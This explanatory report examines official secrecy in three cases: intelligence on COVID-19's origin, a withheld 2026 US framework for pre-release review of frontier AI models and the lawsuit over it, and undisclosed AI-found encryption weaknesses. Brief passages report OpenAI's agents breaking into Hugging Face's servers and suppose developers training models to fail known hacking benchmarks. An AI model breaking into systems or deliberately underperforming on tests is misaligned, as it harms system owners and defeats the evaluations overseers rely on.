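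In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to count visits to more than two million American businesses. They compared neighboring places with different local restrictions. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal orders accounted for only seven. Most of the fall came from people choosing to stay away, especially where they had heard of local deaths. This suggests that many people used frightening information to protect themselves, though fear can also be expensive for shops and restaurants.

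Fear can also hurt other people. At the hearing on 12 March, Representative Ayanna Pressley said that some restaurants in Boston's Chinatown had lost up to 80% of their business, which she blamed on misinformation and paranoia. Shoppers also emptied supermarket shelves that month. These harms occurred even though the President was playing down the danger, and accurate advice about where the risk lay would probably have reduced some of them. The research gives officials good reason to consider how they word a warning, but much less reason to withhold one.

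### Intelligence on the origin of the virus

The virus first appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with markets that sold live wild animals and with a major centre of coronavirus research, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The two main hypotheses are that people caught the virus from an infected animal or that it escaped through a research-related accident. As with the Sverdlovsk outbreak, much of the argument has relied on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

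The COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023 passed both houses of Congress without opposition, and President Joe Biden signed it on 20 March. It required the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, to declassify all information about possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the pandemic within 90 days, including the names, symptoms and roles of any researchers there who had fallen ill in autumn 2019. The director could redact only what was necessary to protect sources and methods.

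The resulting report, released on 23 June 2023, was about ten pages long. It said that several unnamed researchers had been ill that autumn, with some symptoms that fitted COVID-19 but could have had other causes. The agencies thought the illnesses neither supported nor refuted either hypothesis. They also had no indication that the institute had possessed the virus, or a close ancestor of it, before the pandemic. The report summarized the evidence but included almost none of the underlying reports, so readers could not tell whether the law's exception for sources justified everything left out.

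The agencies disagreed about the origin. The table gives the positions that were public by the end of January 2025.

| Body | Most likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments | Infected animal | Low |
| Four agencies, not named | Infected animal | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low, according to press reports |
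| CIA | Research-related | Low |
| One other agency, not named | Undecided | None given |

Confidence here describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the conclusion. Low confidence generally means that the information is thin, fragmentary or from doubtful sources. Moderate confidence means that it is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for high confidence. An agency can therefore call one origin "more likely" with low confidence if the evidence favors that origin but the agency does not much trust it.

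The CIA, which had been undecided in 2023, announced on 25 January 2025 that it now judged a laboratory origin more likely. John Ratcliffe, who had long favoured that hypothesis, had become its director two days earlier. Officials said that analysts had reached the judgement before he arrived, by re-examining existing intelligence rather than from new information. The agency added that both origins remained plausible. Because the analysis is secret, outsiders cannot see which evidence the analysts reconsidered or why they gave it more weight.

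The number of agencies that favour a hypothesis is a poor guide to whether it is right, because the agencies share much of the same intelligence and five that agree may be relying on one report. The 2023 report also said that the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident for different reasons. They may have had two independent lines of evidence, or each may have been unconvinced by the other's evidence, and the public has no way to find out which.

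### The German assessment

In March 2025 the German newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had put the probability that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory at 80% to 95%. According to the newspapers, the BND had used public data and material it had obtained from Chinese research institutions in a secret operation. Angela Merkel's government kept the assessment secret, and so did Olaf Scholz's for most of its term. At the end of 2024 officials asked outside scientists to examine it under a duty of confidentiality.

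The German figure is difficult to compare with the CIA's judgement, although it sounds much firmer. The BND estimated the probability of a laboratory origin, while the CIA's "low" described its evidence. The BND has not published the documents or reasoning behind its estimate. Keeping the operation secret may have been justified if it protected people in China, but that does not explain as well why the government waited more than four years to ask independent scientists to check the conclusion. They could have done so in confidence in 2020.

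### The 2026 releases and what outsiders can check

On 18 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, released another set of records. NDTV Profit's *Gabbard Drops Bombshell, Claims Fauci Funded Wuhan Research Where COVID Originated* (2026) says they came from a year-long review. Gabbard said the records showed that Fauci and intelligence officials had tried to shape the assessments, and that Fauci had lied to Congress in 2024. Her office cited whistleblowers who said analysts had faced retaliation for taking the laboratory hypothesis seriously, and it referred several of these complaints to the intelligence agencies' inspector general.

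Fauci had called the accusation of a cover-up "preposterous" at the 2024 hearing. He has said that both origins are plausible but that he thinks the evidence leans towards a natural one. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the new documents and that the agencies still had no definitive conclusion.

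If the claims about pressure on analysts are true, they are a reason to trust the earlier assessments less. They would not show where the virus came from, because a biased process can still reach the right answer. An official who chooses which records to declassify may have a view about what they prove, and readers cannot compare the selected records with those that remain secret.

Scientists outside government can examine much of the evidence without classified intelligence. They have published data on where many early patients lived, genetic sequences of the virus, and tests of samples from the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Supporters of a natural origin point to the early cases clustered around the market and to genetic traces of susceptible animals there. Critics respond that doctors may have looked hardest for cases near the market,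 and that nobody has found an infected animal. Supporters of a laboratory origin cite the Wuhan Institute of Virology's work on related viruses and a 2018 proposal to alter some of them, which the US government declined to fund, but their critics say no public evidence places the virus in a laboratory before the outbreak.

Some of the missing evidence is in China. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group said that the Chinese government had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, or detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets and about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. The organisation had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports. Declassifying every American file might therefore not settle where the virus came from.

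More disclosure could still show how good the agencies' reasoning was. In November 2026 a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed the claim by the Director of National Intelligence's office that it could not release more. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, published by the non-profit newsroom U.S. Right to Know, reports his view that the documents remained readable after officials had removed the sensitive parts. If he is right, the office could publish at least some of them in that form. But a readable document can still reveal its source to someone in Beijing who knows which few people had the information. Outsiders would need an independent reviewer with a security clearance to tell them whether these documents would do so.

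## The undisclosed US framework for reviewing frontier AI models, 2026

In the summer of 2026, US officials wrote, but did not publish, seven pages of rules for examining the most capable AI models before release. In August a White House official indicated that the rules were unclassified, but in October the government refused to release them, partly on the ground that they were classified. The presidential order behind the rules had put the government's secret tests of AI models into a separate process, so the dispute is mostly about procedure: who takes part, what they have agreed to, and who gets to use a new model first.

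### Claude Mythos Preview and the draft order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to selected technology companies and other organisations so that they could fix their products before attackers had a similar model.

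The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and published its results the same month. The model succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

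Such a model could help attackers find flaws, but it could also help defenders if they got it first and had time to install fixes. This gave the government a reason to want access to new models before their public release.

Trump at first declined to sign an executive order on AI testing because he thought it too regulatory, according to commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The version he signed on 2 June was almost the same, but gave the government up to 30 days with a model before release instead of 90.

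### What the order of 2 June requires

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a secret test and design a voluntary framework.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. Agencies must also decide how capable a model has to be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order defines that term only by cyber ability, so being able to help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not make a model covered.

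The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. The wording does not make clear whether this means setting the threshold, judging each model or both. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the power went to the head of an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Agencies had to consult NIST when designing the test, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director must consult on the determination.

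The NSA has the expertise for this work, but it has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that is unusually good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. Under the order, government access is subject to "use" and nondisclosure requirements, which might stop the NSA from using a company's unreleased model for its own operations. The framework would presumably detail any such limits.

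The framework itself is supposed to let developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

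Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, although they are often described as a delay before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may then have exclusive access, so a developer that followed the framework could keep a model from the public for much longer than a month.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The phrase limits what officials can claim to do under section 3, but does not remove the government's powers under other laws. A later clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt coerced could not sue based on the disclaimer.

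The second section, on defence, gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI companies and infrastructure operators join voluntarily. It also directed officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Classified government work on AI predates this order. President Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, had a classified annex on matters such as countering adversaries' use of AI. In the public part, Biden told the NSA to develop rapid classified tests of whether AI models could assist cyberattacks, and gave the Energy Department similar work on nuclear risks. He also made a civilian body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, the main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The 2026 order kept the classified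 testing but gave the NSA a more central role.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and long before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two AI models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use Claude Mythos 5 or its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of laws written to control transfers of sensitive technology.

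According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over the framework, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and access to both models stopped worldwide. The department then restored Mythos 5 for "trusted partners" whom it did not name, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. In late June OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. No public order recorded that agreement.

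These events bear on whether the framework is voluntary. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security on 8 June that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licensing system, because the order invoked no statute and Congress had passed none. Four days later the department used an existing statute. Whether export law covers merely using a model is disputed, but a company with ninety minutes to respond has little chance to test the question in court. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the episode might preview how the government would regulate AI in practice.

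### GOLD EAGLE and the decision not to publish

On 14 July the White House announced that the clearinghouse had started work under the name GOLD EAGLE. A press release described it as a "new operational model for cyber defense" that was already receiving reports of flaws and deciding which to deal with first. The White House did not name the participating companies, explain the terms they had accepted or cite a law that established the clearinghouse.

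GOLD EAGLE does rely on one statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats with the government. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them, and a senior official admitted at the launch that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". As Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued, Congress was being asked to renew the legal protection for a programme whose terms it had not seen.

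On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official explained why the White House would not release it by saying that some things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official seems to have meant that the framework was unclassified, though the remark was about unclassified things in general.

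Anyone following the subject in mid-August could have sorted the information into three layers:

- **Classified by the order.** The benchmark, which includes the tasks the government sets for each model. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- **Withheld, but apparently unclassified.** The text of the framework, the companies taking part, the identities of the trusted partners and how officials choose them, GOLD EAGLE's terms, and the legal basis for both programmes.
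- **Public.** The order, the GOLD EAGLE press release, the fact that the framework existed, and press reports that it did not cover open models, which anyone can download.

Protect Democracy alleges that officials had shared the framework and the terms of both programmes with a select group of AI developers but not with the public.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy is a non-profit group that opposes what it sees as a drift towards authoritarian government in the United States. On 7 August it sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, and records identifying the companies involved in each programme and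 the legal authority for it. The group said it did not want classified information, including the benchmark and its thresholds.

The group asked the agencies for faster processing because new models were coming out every few weeks and Congress would soon have to decide about the 2015 Act. ONCD answered on 17 August that it would need more than the usual 20 days because its resources were limited. The Treasury and the export bureau did not answer the request for faster processing within the ten days the law allows. The science office said the request had to be sent by a different route. On 1 September the group sued in the federal court in Washington and asked for the records by the end of the month.

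The two sides then negotiated. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, records that disclosed GOLD EAGLE's terms to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month.

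ONCD refused the request on behalf of all four agencies in a letter on Friday 30 October. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The letter included a Vaughn index, the list an agency provides in such a lawsuit to describe each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the contents of the index.

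| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The earliest record in the index that names trusted partners is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was therefore already clearing organisations for early access to a model while it was still writing the rules for doing so.

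In the index, the government justified withholding the trusted partners' names by saying they were derived from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. This suggests that developers propose customers as trusted partners and officials approve them. If so, an organisation that is not already a customer of a leading AI company may have no way onto the list.

The only record the agencies identified on legal authority was the draft executive order from May, which includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. That is little documentation for a programme of this importance, but it does not show that the framework is unlawful. The government needs little authority to accept a company's offer to show it a model, though it would need much more to stop a company that refused. The index listed nothing described as terms for GOLD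 EAGLE.

As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

### Unclassified in August, classified in October

Exemption 1 requires proper classification, so claiming it for the framework conflicts with what the White House official suggested in August. The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely about the programme in general. Another possible explanation is that the framework quotes or closely describes the secret benchmark, in which case officials applying the NSA's markings would have had to classify those passages. That would justify removing the passages, but not obviously withholding all seven pages, because the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government maintains that nothing can be separated.

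Another explanation is that someone classified the framework after the August remark, possibly after Protect Democracy had asked for it. Section 1.7 of the 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify a record after receiving a request for it, if the government has not already properly released it to the public. They must consider each document separately, and the information must meet the ordinary conditions for classification. The agency's head, its deputy head or the senior official responsible for classification must take part personally or direct the work. These safeguards exist because a request for an embarrassing record gives officials a motive to classify it.

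A late classification would be lawful if officials followed these steps, but they would need a good explanation for why they considered the framework a risk to national security in October and not when they finished it in July. After OpenAI reported on 26 August how its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, officials may have become more worried about what attackers could learn. The government's stated grounds, as Bot Mutiny reports them, do not mention such a change.

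The claim is also hard to reconcile with the emails, since officials are allowed to send classified information only over approved systems. Some AI company staff have clearances, so the government may have sent these messages over a secure network. If it used ordinary email, either the names were not classified at the time or officials mishandled them. The government could invoke the rule on compilations and argue that disclosing the full list would be harmful even if disclosing one name would not.

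The letter warns of "grave damage" to national security, which does not match the wording for any of the three classification levels. This may be careless drafting, but readers cannot tell which level the government is claiming.

A court is unlikely to order release just because of an anonymous remark to a reporter. The federal appeals court in Washington generally treats an earlier disclosure as grounds for release only if it was official and revealed the same specific information. The White House official revealed none of the framework's contents. But a judge could reasonably ask the government to state under oath who classified the document, when and why, and could read the seven pages in private.

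### The other exemptions

Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order well, since the draft came before the decision and includes legal advice. It fits the framework less well because the version dated 31 July appears to be final. Since 1975 the Supreme Court has held that agencies cannot use this exemption to hide the rules they apply. The government could reply that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so is not a rule.

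The government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected a similar claim for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, because the White House had circulated it well beyond the President's close advisers. If officials gave the framework to private companies, they circulated it further than the White House had circulated the directive.

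Exemption 3 depends on the 2015 information-sharing Act, which protects threat information and defensive techniques that companies give to the government. A government document on how to review AI models appears to be neither. Exemption 4, for confidential business information, fits customer lists better, since companies usually keep those private. But it would not cover the government's own criteria for approving a customer, because no company supplied them.

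### Reasons for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmark. If the tasks became public, they would end up in the data that developers use to train models, and a model might then score high only because it had seen the answers. A developer might also want a low score if covered models must wait a month or more for release. It could train its model to fail the known tasks, or stop improving the model's hacking skills just short of a known threshold.

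Publishing a threshold would also give foreign governments information about American defences. If the NSA considers a model dangerous once it can carry out a certain kind of attack, a rival might infer that many American networks cannot withstand that attack.

Companies also have more reason to cooperate if they trust the government to keep their secrets. An unreleased model reveals a company's commercial plans, and its test results may expose unfixed weaknesses. Since the framework is formally voluntary, a company that feared publicity could decline to take part. The government's work with Anthropic on nuclear questions had already shown that an agency that works in secret and a private developer can exchange useful information under agreed limits.

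There is also a legitimate reason to withhold the trusted partners' names, at least for a while. Spies could use a list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking model to find the least protected place to steal it from. This reason weakens once the model is on general sale.

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework* reports the White House's position that some aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. That is a fair reason to keep the benchmark secret, but Protect Democracy never requested the benchmark. Neither argument gives a strong reason to hide how a company applies for review, how long the review can last, what the NSA may do with a model during those weeks, or what happens if officials and the developer disagree.

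### Objections to the secrecy

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The best evidence is the June export controls, because a developer that has seen Commerce cut off a competitor's models has reason to accept whatever the government proposes. But the claim is hard to prove while the framework is secret. Its text might give companies real freedom to refuse, in which case publishing it would help the government's case.

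The framework may also favour established companies. Protect Democracy points out that makers of open-source software seem to have no way to become trusted partners, and that businesses cannot tell whether a competitor has had early access. A bank that receives a strong model a month before its rivals can repair its systems first and perhaps build products with it. Some favouritism is unavoidable when early access goes to the operators of important systems, but published criteria would let others see whether they qualified.

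Politics adds to the concern. In its request, Protect Democracy cited Wall Street Journal reporting that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that tried to limit how the government could use their technology. Neither offers evidence that donations or grudges affected any decision under the framework, but both argue that outsiders could not detect such influence if it occurred.

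People outside the government also had to make decisions without knowing the rules. California's legislature was considering its own AI standards and could not tell whether they duplicated or contradicted the federal ones. Two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors could not judge how long a government review might delay the next product. The commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* notes that even within AI companies, most employees lack clearances. It objects to the administration's classifying the details of the whole system, although the order itself classified only the benchmark.

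Safety researchers also complain that if officials announce a model has passed the review, the public will have to take their word for it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Others could compare the accounts and look for mistakes. By contrast, nobody outside the government's programme can say whether its review looks for this kind of behaviour.

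Publishing the framework would answer only part of this complaint, because its seven pages of procedure would not show whether the classified tests were any good. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed more basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

### Published tests in Britain and America

AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows that a government can tell the public much about a model's hacking abilities without releasing the test. AISI published the success rates, described the simulated network in general terms and explained the limits of the result. It did not publish solutions that a developer could train on.

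AISI is also only partly open, since it relies on companies for access and chooses what to publish. When it released some of its first results in May 2024, it identified the models only by colour. Publication is easier for AISI because it cannot delay a model's release, and a company gains less by manipulating a test that has no direct consequences. An American test that decides which models the framework covers needs more protection, but mainly for its tasks and threshold.

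The United States used to publish comparable work. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and published reports on both. The American institute, which is part of NIST, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued to publish assessments, including one of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. The administration has since told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, which leaves Americans more dependent on the British institute and the companies for information about the models their government examines.

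AISI's access to new models may not be secure. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The order gives the US government access before any "other trusted partners". If officials count AISI as one of those partners, it might receive new models later than before, or only with US agreement.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page public accord on AI safety, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. CAISI was renamed CAISSI that autumn.

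On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is vice chair. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, reports that Michael said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". His statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are free to stay out of the framework. The Cato Institute objects that no statute or published standard sets out what cooperation requires, and that nobody has said which agency will judge whether the companies keep their promises.

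The force is supposed to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

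## The undisclosed AI discoveries about encryption, December 2026

In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies announced that they knew of weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but did not say what the weaknesses were. Two days before the first announcement, one of the companies, Anthropic, had published a separate set of findings about encryption in full, which allows a comparison between an open discovery and a secret one. The situation was still developing on 5 December, when the companies first described their role.

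### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Bank payments, medical records and private messages rely on it. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a key over an open line. It uses mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Related methods produce digital signatures, which show that a message or software update came from the right sender and that nobody has altered it. No one has proved that the underlying problems are hard, but experts trust them because many people have tried to solve them and failed.

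A large quantum computer, which would use the physics of very small particles to calculate, could solve the mathematical problems that protect most public-key systems in use. Nobody has built one big enough. The US standards body NIST has been publishing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, since 2024, and organisations are slowly switching to them.

The switch is urgent for some information even if nobody can break the old methods yet. A spy agency can copy encrypted traffic today, store it and wait until it has a way to read it, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether this matters. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. There is a problem if

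x + y > z

If replacing the old encryption takes four years and a break is ten years away, medical records that should stay private for 25 years fail the test, while a login code that matters for one minute passes. If a discovery brings the break forward to three years away, even login codes fail, because people will still be using the old encryption for a year after the break.

Digital signatures are less exposed to harvesting than encrypted data, because a forger must be able to break the signature scheme at the time of the forgery. However, some equipment checks software updates using a method built into its hardware, and its owners may keep it for decades.

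### The lattice papers of 30 November

Rumours began before anyone had published anything. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that on Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of a coming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday an Anthropic engineer linked to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of experts. People took the link as a hint, and the engineer had to explain that he was not announcing anything. Some speculated that AI was about to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve.

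On Monday Anthropic released four papers containing results obtained with unreleased versions of its model Claude. The main one describes a way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the hard problems involve finding particular points in it. Structured lattices have extra patterns that make encryption more efficient but that an attacker may be able to exploit. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

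The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), issued the same day, explains that the main result is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns how fast the computation needed for an attack grows with the size of the system. That computation grows much more slowly than experts had believed, so the new method would beat older ones at some enormous size. At the sizes people use, it needs vastly more computation than the older attacks, which are already impractical. According to The Tech Portal, the group said the attack would need a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. The group expected the attack to improve but did not know whether improvements would ever threaten real systems. It advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards,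 at the highest security level they could manage.

Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits also concluded that the papers do not break lattice-based cryptography, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026).

Anthropic had shown the results to several of the group's 21 members on 16 November and had given drafts to the US government, so an informed assessment was ready on the day of publication. But this also meant that, while rumours spread, some people knew the news was undramatic and mostly could not say so. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) describes the frustration of Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft. He reassured cryptocurrency owners himself, then asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me" and allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle".

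### Two statements on 2 December

The NSA restarted the speculation on Wednesday by telling the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems handle intelligence, military command and classified data. The agency said the AI companies' discoveries and quantum computing together presented a "significant threat".

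In a calmer statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat".

Neither statement identified the companies or the vulnerable methods. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA also did not say whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public. Two details that Matishak and Martin pointed out hinted that they did. The agency had referred to companies in the plural, and its guidance still recommended the lattice standards that Anthropic's papers had called into question.

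Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call to migrate. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, said he had been briefed but could not give details. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster but recommended "a measured approach" for most users (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

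Readers guessed at what the agencies had left out. Tangermann (2026) was headlined *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, but the NSA had not said this. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Cryptocurrency owners had a reason to worry, because they prove their ownership with digital signatures. But most investors knew no more about the weaknesses than anyone else, so the price movements are not evidence of how serious the weaknesses are.

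On 3 December White House officials met six of the companies that had signed the September accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes the meeting as mainly about deadlines for internal controls and outside audits. Both sides repeated that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

### What the companies confirmed on 5 December

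In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, which rest on different principles, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

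The government coordinated its message with theirs. *The world is not ending* (2026) takes its title from an American official who told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that bank accounts were not being drained and that nobody needed to hoard food.

The discoveries are best called undisclosed, because the official statements and the main press reports up to 5 December do not describe them as classified. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Private discoveries generally fall outside the 2009 order on classification, though officials could have classified the NSA's own analysis of the findings.

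### What defenders and attackers can do with a bare warning

The strongest defense of withholding the details is that the remedy already exists. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the steps the agency wants operators to take: find out where they use each kind of encryption, require the new standards in anything they buy, plan to replace hardware they cannot update, and make sure they can quickly swap one encryption method for another. Operators can do all of this without knowing the flaw. In Sverdlovsk, by contrast, doctors and residents would have acted differently had they known that the spores had come through the air.

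The details would still help defenders decide what to fix first. A hospital that can afford to replace a tenth of its systems this year cannot tell which ones use the weakened methods. It may also struggle to learn how long it has. Even the federal timetable is unclear from the reporting. Otto writes that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the government's deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin say the order kept 2035 and set earlier dates only for the most important systems.

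Attackers also learned from the warning. Before 2 December a foreign research team could not be sure that such weaknesses existed or that AI could find them, and afterwards it had good reason to look. The public reassurances then narrowed the search. On Wednesday an investor, Nic Carter, offered two guesses about what lay behind the warning, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). On Saturday the companies ruled out one of them, the lattice results, to calm people who were about to adopt the new standards, and they could hardly have encouraged migration without doing so.

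How much this helped attackers depends on how close they already were to finding the weaknesses themselves. The companies wrote that American laboratories "are not the only research labs", and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which supports her view, though they have not said whether they found the same one. Without the dates of discovery, outsiders cannot work out how long the government and the companies waited before warning anyone.

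Anthropic sent its lattice results to independent cryptographers two weeks before releasing them publicly. The companies instead took the undisclosed weaknesses to the government, and at least one other technology executive received a briefing. Neither the companies nor the agencies have named an independent cryptographer who has checked the findings. Millions of organisations are now relying on the claim that the new standards avoid these weaknesses, which an independent cryptographer could confirm without revealing the method.

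### Judging the difference in tone

The two statements of 2 December can both be true, because a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. The NSA's release also included quantum computing in the threat, and it addressed people whose information may have to stay secret for decades. By Mosca's test, a break in encryption ten years away is urgent for a diplomatic cable but of little concern for a card payment.

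Outsiders can learn more about the danger from what the informed parties do than from how they describe it. Anthropic and OpenAI are replacing their own encryption years ahead of plan, which is expensive and suggests that they take the danger seriously. They are also taking months to do it, which would be reckless if they expected the encryption to fail within days. In its guidance, the NSA accepts larger versions of some older methods as a stopgap for systems that their owners cannot yet upgrade. That would be odd advice if officials thought those versions were about to fail, though the NSA may just be repeating existing policy.

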